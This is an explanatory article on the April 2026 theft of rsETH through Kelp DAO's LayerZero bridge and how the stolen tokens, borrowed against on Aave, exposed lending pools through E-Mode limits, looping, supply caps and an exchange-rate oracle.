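# How the April 2026 rsETH hack spread into Aave and other DeFi lending markets

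## What rsETH and Aave are, and how pooled lending works

The rsETH hack was the theft of about $292 million in crypto-assets on 18 April 2026. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) lists it as the largest loss in decentralised finance (DeFi) in the first half of that year. DeFi is lending, trading and similar business that people conduct through smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and move them by fixed rules, without a bank. The stolen asset, rsETH, is a token from a service named Kelp DAO. It represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, that its owners are using to earn a yield.

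The thief used most of the tokens as collateral to borrow ether on Aave, the largest DeFi lending platform, instead of selling them. Depositors feared that nobody would repay those loans and withdrew about $9 billion in two days, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*.

The damage spread through ordinary lending rules, without anyone breaking into Aave. OpenZeppelin, a smart contract auditing company, concluded from the public evidence that every contract involved had run as written. To understand how the damage spread, it helps to know what an rsETH token is a claim on and what happens to a deposit once it enters an Aave pool.

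### Staked ether, restaked ether and rsETH

Ethereum depends on validators, operators who check transactions and put up ether as security for their good conduct. Locking up ether for this purpose is called staking. Stakers earn a yield, but they can lose part of their stake if the validator fails in its duties, and they cannot withdraw their ether immediately. Liquid staking services such as Lido stake users' ether for them and issue a receipt that users can trade in the meantime. Aave accepts Lido's receipt in a form called wstETH.

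Restaking means pledging ether that is already staked as security for additional services, through a platform such as EigenLayer. The owner earns additional rewards but takes on additional risk of losing the ether. Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking*, list rsETH as the second-largest liquid restaking token in October 2025, backed by $1.97 billion. Ether.fi's token was much larger, at $11.21 billion.

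A user who deposits ether or a staked-ether token with Kelp receives newly minted rsETH. Kelp's contracts distribute the deposits among operators, and the rewards go into the shared pool. Kelp DAO's *rsETH*, an early prospectus for the token, defines it as fractional ownership of the underlying assets. Rewards therefore increase the amount of ether each token represents, while a holder's number of tokens stays the same. Holders can redeem rsETH through Kelp, which pays out at the current exchange rate and destroys the token, or sell it on an exchange without waiting.

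By April 2026, one rsETH represented about 1.07 ether. The prices in Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) work out to roughly $2,473 per rsETH and $2,312 per ether. That ratio normally only rises, and slowly, regardless of ether's dollar price. Lenders of ether like such collateral because a crash in ether's price reduces the dollar value of both the debt and the collateral.

### Copies on other networks

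Transactions on Ethereum are expensive, so much DeFi activity takes place on cheaper networks built on top of it, called Layer 2 networks (L2s), such as Arbitrum, Base and Mantle. Because an rsETH token cannot leave Ethereum, a holder who wants to use it on Arbitrum sends it to Kelp's bridge. The bridge locks the token in a contract on Ethereum, called the lockbox, and mints a copy on Arbitrum. When someone sends the copy back, the bridge destroys it and releases a token from the lockbox. On some networks, the copy is listed as wrsETH.

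The copies are good only while this relation holds:

*rsETH in the lockbox ≥ copies of rsETH on all other networks combined*

The weak point is that Ethereum cannot read another network's records, so the lockbox releases real tokens based on somebody's report that a copy is gone. All the networks also draw on the same lockbox. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) point out in *Lessons Not Learned* that any one route that can release tokens from a shared backing can drain the backing for every network. Someone holding rsETH on Base therefore depends on whoever vouches for messages from Unichain, another L2, even if they have never used Unichain.

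Sevim and Torres had warned that offering restaking tokens on more networks attracts users but adds bridge risks to the risks of restaking. They focused on Renzo's ezETH, a competitor to rsETH, and judged the bridged amounts too small to endanger the staking and restaking system as a whole.

### The theft

Kelp's bridge ran on LayerZero, a system for passing messages between blockchains. LayerZero lets each application choose how many independent verifiers must confirm a message, and Kelp required one for messages from Unichain. The attacker tampered with servers that this verifier used to read Unichain. At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026, a forged message that the verifier had approved reached Ethereum, falsely indicating that 116,500 rsETH had been destroyed on Unichain. The lockbox then released 116,500 rsETH, which LayerZero (2026) estimated was worth about $292 million, leaving 223 of its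 116,723 rsETH. The same verifier approved a second forged message, for another 40,000 rsETH, but that message failed on arrival because Kelp had by then frozen the receiving address.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike, security firms that LayerZero hired to investigate, attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence and to its TraderTraitor hacking group with medium confidence. TRM Labs, a blockchain forensics firm, told Bloomberg in May that the hackers appeared to have used AI, which it inferred from the attack's sophistication. In November, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) still described the use of AI in such thefts as unconfirmed.

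Ahmadvand and colleagues found the single-verifier setting in public blockchain data from before the attack, so anyone assessing rsETH as collateral could have found it too. LayerZero, which has its own reputation to protect, says Kelp had once required two verifiers on the bridge and then reduced the number.

The bridge had released existing rsETH to the thief, not counterfeit tokens, and all of Kelp's staked ether was still there. OpenZeppelin's description of the rsETH that later turned up on Aave as backed by nothing is therefore too simple. But there were now more claims on the ether, because the thief had the tokens that the lockbox used to hold for L2 holders, who still had their copies. Two days later, Aave estimated that there was enough ether to back 629,689 rsETH, but claims for about 741,900.

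Someone had to bear the loss, and there was no agreed rule for deciding who. Aave's contractors reasoned in their incident report that rsETH on Ethereum appeared sound, since Kelp's staking deposits back it directly, and that the shortfall was in the lockbox backing the copies on other networks. A reader objected on Aave's forum that, under Kelp's and LayerZero's own documentation, every rsETH holder on every network has an equal claim on a single pool of ether. The decision was Kelp's, and until Kelp made it, nobody could say with confidence what rsETH was worth on Ethereum or elsewhere.

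### How an Aave pool works

Aave keeps a common reserve for each token it handles. Depositors add tokens to the reserve and earn interest paid by the borrowers who draw from it. Aave's documentation calls depositors suppliers, and they receive aTokens as receipts. For example, someone who deposits WETH, which is ether in the standard token form that lending contracts use, receives aWETH. Depositors never deal with any particular borrower. There is no credit check, and a loan has no due date. To secure repayment, borrowers must first deposit collateral worth more than the loan.

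People who borrow less than they already own usually want either to get cash without selling an asset they expect to rise or to buy more of that asset. Holders of the AAVE token, voting as the Aave DAO, decide which assets count as collateral and on what terms.

In April 2026 Aave's third version, V3, had 23 markets on 20 blockchains, and 11 of those markets listed rsETH or wrsETH. Each market has its own reserves. The main market on Ethereum, Aave V3 Core, had about 2.58 million WETH in deposits on 20 April, compared with 143,000 on Arbitrum and 47,000 on Mantle.

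How much of a reserve is out on loan at any moment is its utilisation:

*utilisation = amount borrowed ÷ amount deposited*

Cyfrin Updraft, a training site for blockchain developers, gives the example of an Aave reserve of DAI, a token that tracks the dollar. Depositors had put in $160.37 million, and 72% of it was on loan, a share known as the reserve's utilisation. The other $44.91 million was its available liquidity. Any depositor could withdraw on demand, but only out of that sum. Once it was gone, the remaining depositors would have to wait until a borrower repaid or somebody made a new deposit.

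Aave relies on the interest rate to keep this from happening. The rate climbs gently until utilisation reaches a chosen optimum and steeply from there on. With *U* for utilisation and *U\** for the optimum, the formula in Aave's technical documentation is:

- up to the optimum: *rate = base + slope 1 × (U ÷ U\*)*
- above the optimum: *rate = base + slope 1 + slope 2 × (U − U\*) ÷ (1 − U\*)*

For example, a reserve might have a base rate of zero, a first slope of 2%, a second slope of 8% and an optimum of 90% (invented but plausible figures). Borrowers would pay 1% a year when 45% of the reserve is on loan, 2% at 90%, 6% at 95% and 10% at 100%. Depositors earn the borrowers' rate times utilisation, less a cut for Aave's treasury, so a shortage of liquidity raises their return too. The higher rates encourage borrowers to repay and attract new deposits. This assumes that borrowers mind the cost,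 which someone who doesn't intend to repay can ignore.

### One loan, from opening to liquidation

The size of a loan relative to its security is its loan-to-value ratio, which Morpho's *Blue Liquidation*, a guide from a competing lender, defines as debt over collateral:

*loan-to-value = value of debt ÷ value of collateral*

Aave sets two limits on this ratio for every collateral asset. The loan-to-value limit, or LTV, is the most a user may borrow at the outset. The liquidation threshold is somewhat higher, and a loan that crosses it is open to liquidation, meaning that outsiders may repay the debt and take the collateral. Aave tracks the distance to the threshold with a single number, for which Aave's *Health Factor* gives the formula:

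*health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold ÷ value of debt*

Below 1, the loan can be liquidated. (With several kinds of collateral, the threshold is their average, weighted by value.)

Suppose a user deposits 5 ether at $2,000 each, $10,000 in all, with an LTV limit of 75% and a liquidation threshold of 80%. The limit allows a loan of up to $7,500. If the user borrows $6,000 of a dollar token, the health factor is 10,000 × 0.8 ÷ 6,000, or 1.33. Ignoring interest, the loan is safe from liquidation until ether falls to $1,500, which reduces the collateral to $7,500.

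Now ether drops to $1,480 and the health factor falls to 0.99. Anyone may act as liquidator, though in practice specialists do this, using software that watches for such loans around the clock. While the health factor is above 0.95 and the debt and the collateral are each worth at least $2,000, a liquidator may repay up to half the debt, which here is $3,000. In exchange, the liquidator receives $3,000 of the user's ether plus a bonus, which is 5% for ether in the examples in Aave's *FAQ*, for a total of $3,150.

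| | Ether price | Collateral | Debt | Loan-to-value | Health factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan opens | $2,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | 60% | 1.33 |
| Ether falls | $1,480 | $7,400 | $6,000 | 81% | 0.99 |
| After liquidation | $1,480 | $4,250 | $3,000 | 71% | 1.13 |

The borrower has lost $150 to the bonus and keeps a smaller, safer loan. The reserve has $3,000 back and depositors have lost nothing, which is how most liquidations are meant to end.

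A sudden collapse is different. Had ether gone straight to $1,000 before any liquidator acted, the collateral would be worth $5,000 against a debt of $6,000. At a health factor of 0.95 or less, liquidators may repay the whole debt, but no one pays $6,000 for $5,000 of ether. With a 5% bonus to earn, they will repay about $4,762 and take everything. The remaining $1,238 is bad debt, a loan with no collateral left behind it:

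*bad debt = value of debt − value of collateral ÷ (1 + liquidation bonus)*, whenever the result is above zero

With a 5% bonus, bad debt begins once the loan-to-value ratio passes about 95%. To prevent it, liquidators have to act while the ratio is between the liquidation threshold and that point, or from 80% to 95% in the example. This range is much narrower under E-Mode, an Aave setting that permits far larger loans when collateral and debt normally move together in price.

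Liquidation also depends on the oracle, the feed that supplies Aave's contracts with prices. The health factor depends on a token's reported price, not on the ether backing it, so a theft of that ether does not trigger liquidations until it lowers the reported price. Liquidators also have to believe they can resell the collateral they seize. If they cannot, the collateral is not liquidated and the debt goes bad, as Aave's own list of risks acknowledges.

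### Why WETH depositors were exposed to rsETH

In each Aave market, everyone who borrows WETH draws on the same reserve, whether they pledge rsETH or other collateral. Depositors cannot choose which kinds of collateral their ether is lent against.

Suppose depositors have supplied 1,000 WETH to a reserve. Borrowers have taken 700 WETH against dollar tokens and wstETH, and 200 WETH against rsETH worth 252 WETH, leaving 100 WETH idle. If rsETH then loses half its value, the rsETH collateral is worth only 126 WETH. Liquidators receive a 5% bonus, so they repay 120 WETH in exchange for all of it. The reserve now has 220 idle WETH and 700 WETH in sound loans, a total of 920 WETH, which is 80 less than it owes depositors.

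If the loss were shared equally, every depositor would lose 8%, including those who had never heard of rsETH. But Aave pays withdrawals in full until its idle WETH runs out, so the first 220 WETH withdrawn would take no loss and the remaining depositors would bear all of it. A depositor who only suspects a shortfall in the reserve therefore has good reason to withdraw before checking the facts.

Such a loss falls on the reserve the borrower drew from, so bad debt in WETH does not directly reduce deposits of dollar tokens in the same market. The loss also stays within its own market, so the reserve on Ethereum does not have to cover a shortfall in the reserve on Mantle. On some reserves, depositors who choose to stake their deposits in Umbrella, Aave's loss cover, take losses before other depositors do.

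Lending can also be divided into separate markets. Morpho's *Collateral, LTV & Health* explains that collateral on Morpho belongs to one particular market, such as the one for borrowing WETH against wstETH. A person who lends only in that market is not exposed to rsETH. The drawback is that the available ether is split among many small pools. On Aave, a borrower can draw on one very large reserve with any approved collateral, and depositors collect interest from all of those borrowers without having to study any of them.

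After the theft, several depositors objected to their exposure to rsETH. One, a large holder of ether on Arbitrum, replied to Aave's incident report that they had never touched rsETH and had no idea how anyone minted it. Another counted four steps between their decision to deposit and the cause of the loss: Kelp, LayerZero's verifier, Aave's listing of the token, and the pool itself. They were right that they had not chosen rsETH. AAVE holders had voted to list it, and the safety of WETH deposits depended on the terms those voters had set.

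## How rsETH became large, highly leveraged collateral on Aave

Those terms loosened in two years. In mid-2024 the two firms that advised the Aave DAO on risk, Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk, wanted to limit rsETH deposits to 8,000 tokens and keep rsETH out of E-Mode. On 9 April 2026, nine days before the theft, Aave V3 Core held 479,596 rsETH, worth about $1.1 billion, and users could borrow ether worth up to 93% of their deposit. LlamaRisk attributed the demand to a single trade, looping, which depends on E-Mode.

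### What E-Mode changes

E-Mode (efficiency mode) loosens Aave's usual borrowing limits for closely matched pairs such as rsETH and ether. For each E-Mode category, the DAO chooses the collateral, the assets users can borrow against it, and the limits.

| | Ordinary limits proposed for rsETH, 2024 | E-Mode limits, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value limit | 72% | 93% |
| Liquidation threshold | 75% | 95% |
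| Liquidation bonus | 7.5% | 1% |
| Fall in rsETH, relative to the debt, that opens a maximum loan to liquidation | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Fall at which bad debt begins if no liquidator has acted | 22.6% | 6.1% |

On Arbitrum and Base, the DAO designed the listing for leveraged trades. In *Onboard rsETH to Arbitrum and Base V3 Instances* (ACI, 2025), Chaos Labs recommended an ordinary loan-to-value limit of 0.05%, which would give users almost no reason to deposit rsETH there except to borrow in E-Mode.

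### The looping trade

Looping multiplies a small gap between two interest rates. Suppose a user starts with rsETH worth 100 ether, deposits it on Aave and borrows 93 WETH. The user buys more rsETH with the WETH and deposits that too. The second deposit supports another loan of 86.5 WETH, which is 93% of 93, and the steps get smaller from there:

| Deposits made | Total collateral (in ether) | Debt (in ether) | Loan-to-value |
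|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 193 | 93 | 48% |
| 3 | 279 | 179 | 64% |
| 5 | 435 | 335 | 77% |
| 10 | 737 | 637 | 86% |
| No end | 1,429 | 1,329 | 93% |

Each deposit is 93% of the one before, so the total approaches a ceiling:

*maximum collateral ÷ starting stake = 1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.93) ≈ 14.3*

A looper earns the staking yield on all of the rsETH and pays interest on all of the debt. With *L* for total collateral divided by the starting stake, and leaving out fees, the yearly return on the stake is:

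*return = yield + (L − 1) × (yield − borrowing rate)*

If rsETH yields a hypothetical 3% a year and WETH costs 2.35% a year to borrow, a user at ten times leverage earns 8.85% a year, almost three times the plain yield. If WETH costs 3.33%, the return is zero, and at 5% the user loses 15% a year. Loopers therefore depend on low WETH borrowing rates.

TokenLogic, a firm that handles financial analysis for the DAO, worked through the same trade with wstETH in late 2025. Lido's yield was 2.5%, and Aave's WETH rate at optimum utilisation was also 2.5%, which left loopers with almost nothing for their risk. TokenLogic proposed cutting that rate to 2.35%. At 90% utilisation, just below the optimum, borrowers would then pay about 2.30%, and a user with 16.83 times leverage would earn 5.68% before fees. By the same arithmetic, the old setting would have given about 3.4%. (TokenLogic took the user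 almost to the liquidation threshold, which is why its leverage is above 14.3.)

Chaos Labs recommended this cut for Core on 16 January 2026. Chaos Labs (2026) wrote that more than a million WETH was idle across Aave's markets and that cheaper loans would attract borrowers. The interest rate that ether depositors received was thus set partly to keep looping profitable.

### From exclusion to 93%

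The first reviews of rsETH, in *Add rsETH to Aave V3 Ethereum* (ACI, 2024), were cautious. The proposal came from the Aave Chan Initiative (ACI), which drafted many of the DAO's proposals. Chaos Labs pointed out that rsETH had traded nearly 3% below the value of its ether in March 2024, a discount that could set off a cascade of liquidations in a highly leveraged market. LlamaRisk agreed and rated rsETH "poor" for its dependencies, citing the way Kelp valued other staking tokens and its reliance on centrally run services outside the blockchain.

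By August 2024 Kelp had opened withdrawals, and the discount had shrunk to about 0.35%. Kelp had also dropped one of the staking tokens behind rsETH and started paying outsiders to report bugs. Both risk firms now supported E-Mode. They also supported valuing rsETH at Kelp's internal exchange rate instead of its market price, so that a brief discount on exchanges would not trigger liquidations.

Aave listed rsETH on Core in November 2024, with E-Mode limits of 92.5% and 94.5%. Users could borrow wstETH or Stader's staking token, ETHx, against it. Within weeks, they filled the first deposit cap of 19,000 rsETH and then a second of 38,000. According to Chaos Labs, all the deposits came through CIAN, a service that runs loops for its customers.

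The increase to 93% and 95% followed in 2025. Chaos Labs acknowledged that rsETH carried more risks than ordinary staked ether, including slower withdrawals and penalties from the additional services it secures. But it judged the increase reasonable because the largest gap in three months between rsETH's market price and its internal rate had been 1.02% and had closed quickly.

LlamaRisk calculated in *rsETH LTV & LT Update* that the higher borrowing limit would raise Aave's maximum exposure by 2.12%. Its figures match ten rounds of deposits, which multiply the starting stake by 7.22 at the old limit and 7.37 at the new one. With unlimited rounds, the multiple would rise from 13.3 to 14.3, or about 7%.

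In a related review, LlamaRisk focused on slashing, the penalty that destroys part of a validator's stake. ETHx made up 14% of rsETH's backing, so it would have to lose 35.7% of its value to pull rsETH down by 5%. LlamaRisk called such a loss unprecedented. The calculation holds for slashing, but a thief can impair rsETH by emptying the lockbox, without any validator losing ether.

Chaos Labs also reported in the 2025 review that wstETH made up 98.42% of the borrowing against rsETH. This does not show that 98% of rsETH collateral was in looping trades, because the figure leaves out collateral with no loan against it, and borrowers may not have used the wstETH to buy more rsETH. The figure also predates WETH loans against rsETH on Core.

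Other evidence suggests that looping dominated. LlamaRisk's *Arbitrum eMode Update* reports that rsETH was used mainly for looping on Arbitrum, and that a single user had borrowed all of the $15.6 million in wstETH outstanding against rsETH. But none of this gives looping's exact share for April 2026.

### Opening the ether reserve to rsETH

By late 2025 Aave had far more ether than borrowers wanted. On 17 November, *Add WETH to the rsETH LST E-Mode on Aave Core Instance* (ACI, 2025) proposed letting users borrow WETH against rsETH on Core, as they already could on Arbitrum and some other networks. ACI expected the change to attract up to $1 billion of rsETH and put the idle ether to use. It made the same proposal for Base a day later.

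LlamaRisk supported the change within days. It saw "minimal incremental risk" because the two assets were closely correlated and similar settings already existed elsewhere. TokenLogic estimated that higher utilisation and the lower WETH rate would together bring in another $8.92 million a year.

Chaos Labs added its support in January 2026. It noted that over the previous year, rsETH had typically traded about 0.1% below the value of the ether backing it, and never more than 0.4% below. It also cited Kelp's prompt redemptions and the variety of operators and staking tokens behind rsETH.

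The change was in force by 9 April, when LlamaRisk described users on Core borrowing ether against rsETH. An angry commenter in *rsETH incident* (2026), a thread on Aave's forum, dated it to three months before the theft, which points to January. The commenter also blamed the change for the 93% limit, but that limit was older.

In November, LlamaRisk put rsETH deposits on Core at $494 million, which works out to about 170,000 rsETH, or about a third of the cap. By 9 April, deposits had nearly tripled and filled the cap.

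### The April caps and the thin market

A supply cap is the most of a token that a market will accept as deposits. In LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026), dated 9 April, the firm recommended two increases for rsETH:

| Market | Cap on 9 April | Recommended cap |
|---|---|---|
| Aave V3 Core (rsETH) | 480,000 | 530,000 |
| Mantle (wrsETH) | 52,000 | 70,000 |

LlamaRisk said it would make the changes through the Risk Steward, which can adjust caps without a full vote. It gave no date, so it is unclear from the post whether the higher caps were in force on 18 April. This matters because the old cap left room for only 404 more rsETH on Core unless other users withdrew some of theirs.

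These caps were very large compared with the market for rsETH. In January, Chaos Labs estimated that a seller could exchange about 4,000 rsETH for ether on Ethereum before the price moved by 5%. On Mantle, LlamaRisk found that selling 480 wrsETH would move the price by 3.24%. In 2024, Chaos Labs set caps at twice the amount that liquidators could sell without losing more than their bonus. That method would have given a cap much closer to 10,000 than to 480,000.

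The risk firms accepted the mismatch because they expected few liquidations. If rsETH holds its value against ether, a loop stays safe even if the market can absorb little rsETH. That logic fails if rsETH loses value for any reason, because everyone would then need to sell at once.

In 2024, Chaos Labs had also cited a rule Aave's community had agreed on, that a cap should not exceed 75% of a token's supply. Kelp had enough ether in April 2026 to back about 630,000 rsETH. The existing Core cap was already 76% of that number, and the new one would have been 84%. LlamaRisk's post did not discuss the rule.

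Sevim and Torres had tested what thin markets could do to ezETH, the competing restaking token, on Aave's market on Linea, another L2. They assumed that every depositor had borrowed the maximum, at a loan-to-value limit of 72.5% and a liquidation threshold of 75%. The fall in price that would expose all of those loans to liquidation is:

*1 − (loan-to-value limit ÷ liquidation threshold) = 1 − (72.5 ÷ 75) ≈ 3.33%*

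Liquidators would then have up to 64,890 ezETH to sell. The local exchange held 149 ezETH, or 0.23% of that amount. Even the main exchanges on Ethereum could absorb only about 8%.

Putting rsETH's E-Mode limits into the formula gives 2.1%. This is a worst case, since few users borrow the maximum. The test also assumes that the oracle follows the market price, which Aave's rsETH oracle did not. The test is more useful as a warning about how little restaking collateral anyone could sell in an emergency. One critic on *rsETH incident* complained that Aave had ignored the study, which was published only a month before the theft.

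### Who looked at the bridge

BGD Labs, then the Aave DAO's technical contractor, reviewed rsETH's bridge for the token's listing on Arbitrum and Base in early 2025. It noted that Kelp relied on LayerZero's own verifier and suggested adding others, but did not make this a condition of the listing. It concluded that there were no major obstacles to listing the token.

LlamaRisk examined the same contracts and found a different weakness, an old function that let whoever controlled one privileged wallet take all the funds in Kelp's deposit pool on Arbitrum. Kelp removed the function after LlamaRisk reported it. LlamaRisk also reasoned that using LayerZero for price updates would add no new risk, because Aave was already exposed to LayerZero through rsETH, every copy of which depended on its messages.

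The later decisions were based mainly on market risk. After the theft, Chaos Labs said its January 2026 analysis had covered rsETH's market and liquidity risk but not the bridge's security. LlamaRisk did not mention the bridge in its April recommendation, and for Mantle it named slashing as the main remaining danger.

Meanwhile, Kelp had kept adding routes. A contributor to *rsETH incident* read the bridge's settings from the blockchain and found 18 incoming routes, 17 of which relied on the same single verifier. Kelp had set up the Unichain route on 2 April 2025, 381 days before the theft, and added another single-verifier route 17 days before the theft. The contributor proposed that Aave check these settings before listing a token and again before raising its limits. Under this rule, reviewers would have checked the Unichain route when they approved WETH borrowing and again when they recommended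 the April caps.

### Chaos Labs leaves

Chaos Labs stopped working for the DAO on 6 April 2026, twelve days before the theft. It had managed Aave's risk settings for more than three years, with "zero material bad debt" by its own account. According to Bankless' *Chaos Labs Announces Departure from Aave Labs*, Chaos Labs cited a "fundamental misalignment" over how to manage risk and said Aave was spending too little on it. Aave Labs, the company that develops the platform, had offered to support a budget of $5 million. Chaos Labs said it would still lose money on that budget, especially with a new version, V4, adding to the work.

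Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, disputed this account. The Defiant's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment* reported that he told the community Chaos Labs had already been winding down its consulting business. Aave Labs was willing to double the budget to $5 million but would not approve $8 million without evidence of the additional work. Chaos Labs had also asked to become the only risk manager and to supply price oracles for new markets. Aave Labs refused, arguing in *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave* that two risk firms made the platform more resilient.

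Chaos Labs' departure left Aave with one risk manager, LlamaRisk. In *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026), published on 7 April, LlamaRisk promised to take over Chaos Labs' work without interruption. Two days later, it recommended the higher rsETH caps. BGD Labs and ACI had announced their own exits earlier in the year, so Aave had lost much of its experience with the token. At most, the departures left fewer people to question the caps. They cannot explain the 93% limit or the decision to lend WETH against rsETH, both of which Chaos Labs had approved.

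### Were the limits reckless?

Critics on the forum asked why a token with so many layers of risk had a limit as high as that of the safest forms of staked ether. In *Anode Delegate Platform*, Anode, which votes on behalf of other AAVE holders, called the 93% listing a risk management failure that had made the damage worse. It made this criticism while supporting the use of the DAO's own money for the repair. SparkLend, a competing lender, had removed rsETH before the theft, so Aave's choice was not the only reasonable one at the time.

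Chaos Labs defended its work by arguing that each contractor had its own area, that Kelp and its infrastructure providers were responsible for bridge security, and that token holders made the final decisions. It also defended looping, arguing that restricting it would have been costly because it had brought in 40% of Aave's revenue in 2025 and accounted for 35% of its total value locked.

The figures show why Aave wanted loopers, but not that the lending terms were safe. Chaos Labs fairly described its responsibilities under its contract, but that arrangement left depositors in a poor position. Kelp controlled the bridge and Chaos Labs studied the market, but nobody had to decide whether the bridge was secure enough for a loan worth 93% of the collateral. Aave later accepted part of the criticism. According to CoinCentral's *Aave Tightens DeFi Risk Checks After LayerZero rsETH Exploit Losses*,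 its postmortem found that reviews of financial risk and contract code were not enough for tokens that depend on cross-chain systems.

A lower loan-to-value limit would have reduced the possible loss. Someone with stolen rsETH worth 1,000 ether could borrow 930 WETH at 93%, but only 720 at the 72% that reviewers had proposed for ordinary loans in 2024. If rsETH then lost 15% of its value, the collateral would be worth 850 ether, which is 80 less than the larger loan but enough to cover the smaller one. Refusing to lend WETH against rsETH would have protected WETH depositors on Core from direct losses on such loans, but the thief could still have borrowed wstETH there at the same 93%.

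## How stolen rsETH became borrowed ether, and why no automatic liquidation followed

At its normal price, the stolen rsETH was worth about $292 million, but the attacker could not have sold it for anything near that. Exchanges on Ethereum could absorb about 4,000 rsETH before the price moved 5%, and the attacker had 29 times as many. The market on Mantle was even thinner.

Borrowing on Aave offered the attacker much better terms than selling the rsETH. In E-Mode, a user could borrow ether worth up to 93% of the rsETH's quoted value, and large deposits did not lower that value as large sales would have. Blockworks Research's *The Kelp Contagion* and Delphi Digital both explain the attacker's choice this way. An honest borrower who doesn't repay a loan loses collateral worth more than the debt. But the attacker had paid nothing for the rsETH, so borrowing against it without repaying amounted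 to selling it at a discount of about 7%.

Borrowing was also fast. Kelp paused its contracts at 18:21 UTC, 46 minutes after the theft. By then, according to Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* (2026), the attacker had borrowed about $236 million, mostly on Aave, with smaller loans on Compound and Euler. Kelp could freeze rsETH but not ether. OAK Research's *KelpDAO Hack* (2026) adds that a sale would have been easy to trace, but this argument is weaker because the loans are just as visible on the blockchain.

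### The eight positions

The attacker split the tokens among seven addresses within minutes and deposited 89,567 rsETH, 77% of the total, on Aave. Aave's incident report lists eight positions because one address borrowed on both Ethereum and Arbitrum. The health factors below are calculated from Aave's dollar values and the 95% liquidation threshold.

| Market | rsETH supplied | WETH borrowed | wstETH borrowed | Health factor |
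|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave V3 Core | 53,000 | 52,460 | – | 1.03 |
| Aave V3 Core | 400 | 394 | – | 1.03 |
| Arbitrum | 12,574 | 12,386 | – | 1.03 |
| Arbitrum | 9,299 | 4,309 | 8 | 2.19 |
| Arbitrum | 8,000 | 7,880 | – | 1.03 |
| Arbitrum | 4,500 | 4,433 | – | 1.03 |
| Arbitrum | 1,024 | 29 | 813 | 1.01 |
| Arbitrum | 770 | 759 | – | 1.03 |
| **Total** | **89,567** | **82,650** | **821** | |

Aave put the health factors at 1.01 to 1.03, but its own figures show an exception on Arbitrum, where the attacker borrowed less than half of what the limit allowed against 9,299 rsETH. It is unclear whether the attacker ran out of time or the pool ran short of WETH.

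The Arbitrum loans depended entirely on E-Mode. At the ordinary borrowing limit of 0.05% that Chaos Labs had recommended for that market, the attacker's $89 million of rsETH there would have secured a loan of about $45,000.

The deposits on Core also suggest that the higher supply cap was already in force. Core held 479,596 rsETH on 9 April, and the attacker added 53,400. To make room, other users would have had to withdraw about 53,000 rsETH in nine days under the old cap of 480,000, but only about 3,000 under the recommended cap of 530,000. A critic who replied to Aave's report also gave the cap as 530,000. If the cap was 530,000, the increase made room for nearly all of the attacker's largest position.

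That position had collateral of $131.07 million and a debt of $121.29 million:

*health factor = $131.07 million × 0.95 ÷ $121.29 million ≈ 1.027*

The price that Aave quoted for rsETH therefore had to fall by about 2.6% relative to ether to open the loan to liquidation:

*1 − (1 ÷ 1.027) ≈ 2.6%*

With E-Mode's 1% liquidation bonus, the collateral would have covered the whole debt until the fall reached about 6.5%. Between those two points, liquidators could have repaid the loan without loss to depositors.

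Interest was also slowly pushing the loan toward liquidation. WETH borrowers on Core paid about 5% a year from 21 April. At that rate, and with no change in the quoted price, the loan would have become eligible for liquidation after about six months.

### Backing, market price and quoted price

Whether the collateral had already fallen by 2.6% depends on which value of rsETH one uses.

The average amount of ether behind each rsETH had clearly fallen. If Kelp spread the shortfall across all holders, each token would lose 15% of its backing and represent about 0.91 ether instead of 1.07. If Kelp left the loss with L2 holders, tokens on Ethereum would lose nothing, but the 152,577 copies on L2s would be backed only by the rsETH in the lockbox. On 20 April, after Kelp's recovery effort, the lockbox held 40,373 rsETH, enough to back 26% of the copies.

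*KelpDAO Postmortem* (2026) reports that the market price of rsETH first fell 3.89% below its normal value relative to ether. The discount reached 6.04% by the end of 19 April and peaked at 19.21% by 22 April.

Some trades took place at much lower prices. *Kelp DAO Restaked ETH price*, an unofficial copy of a CoinMarketCap page, gives a low of $1,464.55 on 19 April. Presto Labs' *Daily Market Brief* (2026) put ether at $2,262 the next day, which would make a fully backed rsETH worth about $2,420. The low was about 39% below that. *Kelp DAO Wrapped rsETH price*, a similar copy, gives a 19 April low of $893.62 for the L2 token, which was 63% below the same estimate.

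About six days later, the L2 token traded between $1,992.80 and $2,255.10. If ether's price had not changed, those prices were 7% to 18% below full value. But the page shows only $63.59 of trading in 24 hours, so they are weak evidence of the price a large holder could have got. The 19% discount better measures how far rsETH fell on Ethereum. The much lower price on L2s suggests that some traders expected L2 holders to bear the loss alone.

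Holders could not sell large amounts of rsETH even at a 19% discount. Lido's EarnETH investment vault had a large rsETH loop on Aave. In its *Kelp Incident Review* (2026), Lido wrote that immediately after the hack there was effectively no reliable way to exchange rsETH for ether at a reasonable price.

Aave's oracle still valued rsETH at about 1.07 ether. Two days after the theft, Aave's incident report valued the attacker's collateral at the full price of about $2,473 per token.

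### Why the oracle kept the old value

The oracle reported Kelp's internal exchange rate, which is the ether in Kelp's staking pool divided by the rsETH issued on Ethereum. The theft only moved existing tokens out of the lockbox, so it changed neither number, and the rate was still correct by that formula. Glassnode notes that the oracle could not detect a loss of backing at the bridge.

More frequent updates would not have helped. Chainlink, a company whose network of independent operators delivers data to blockchains, publishes the rate in its *rsETH / ETH Exchange Rate* feed. A change of 0.0000001% triggers a new reading on Ethereum, while the threshold on Arbitrum is 0.05%.

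An alternative was Chainlink's separate *RSETH / ETH* feed, which tracks the market reference price with a threshold of 0.5%. It could have registered a 2.6% fall, but Aave's risk firms had wanted to ignore that kind of market discount in 2024.

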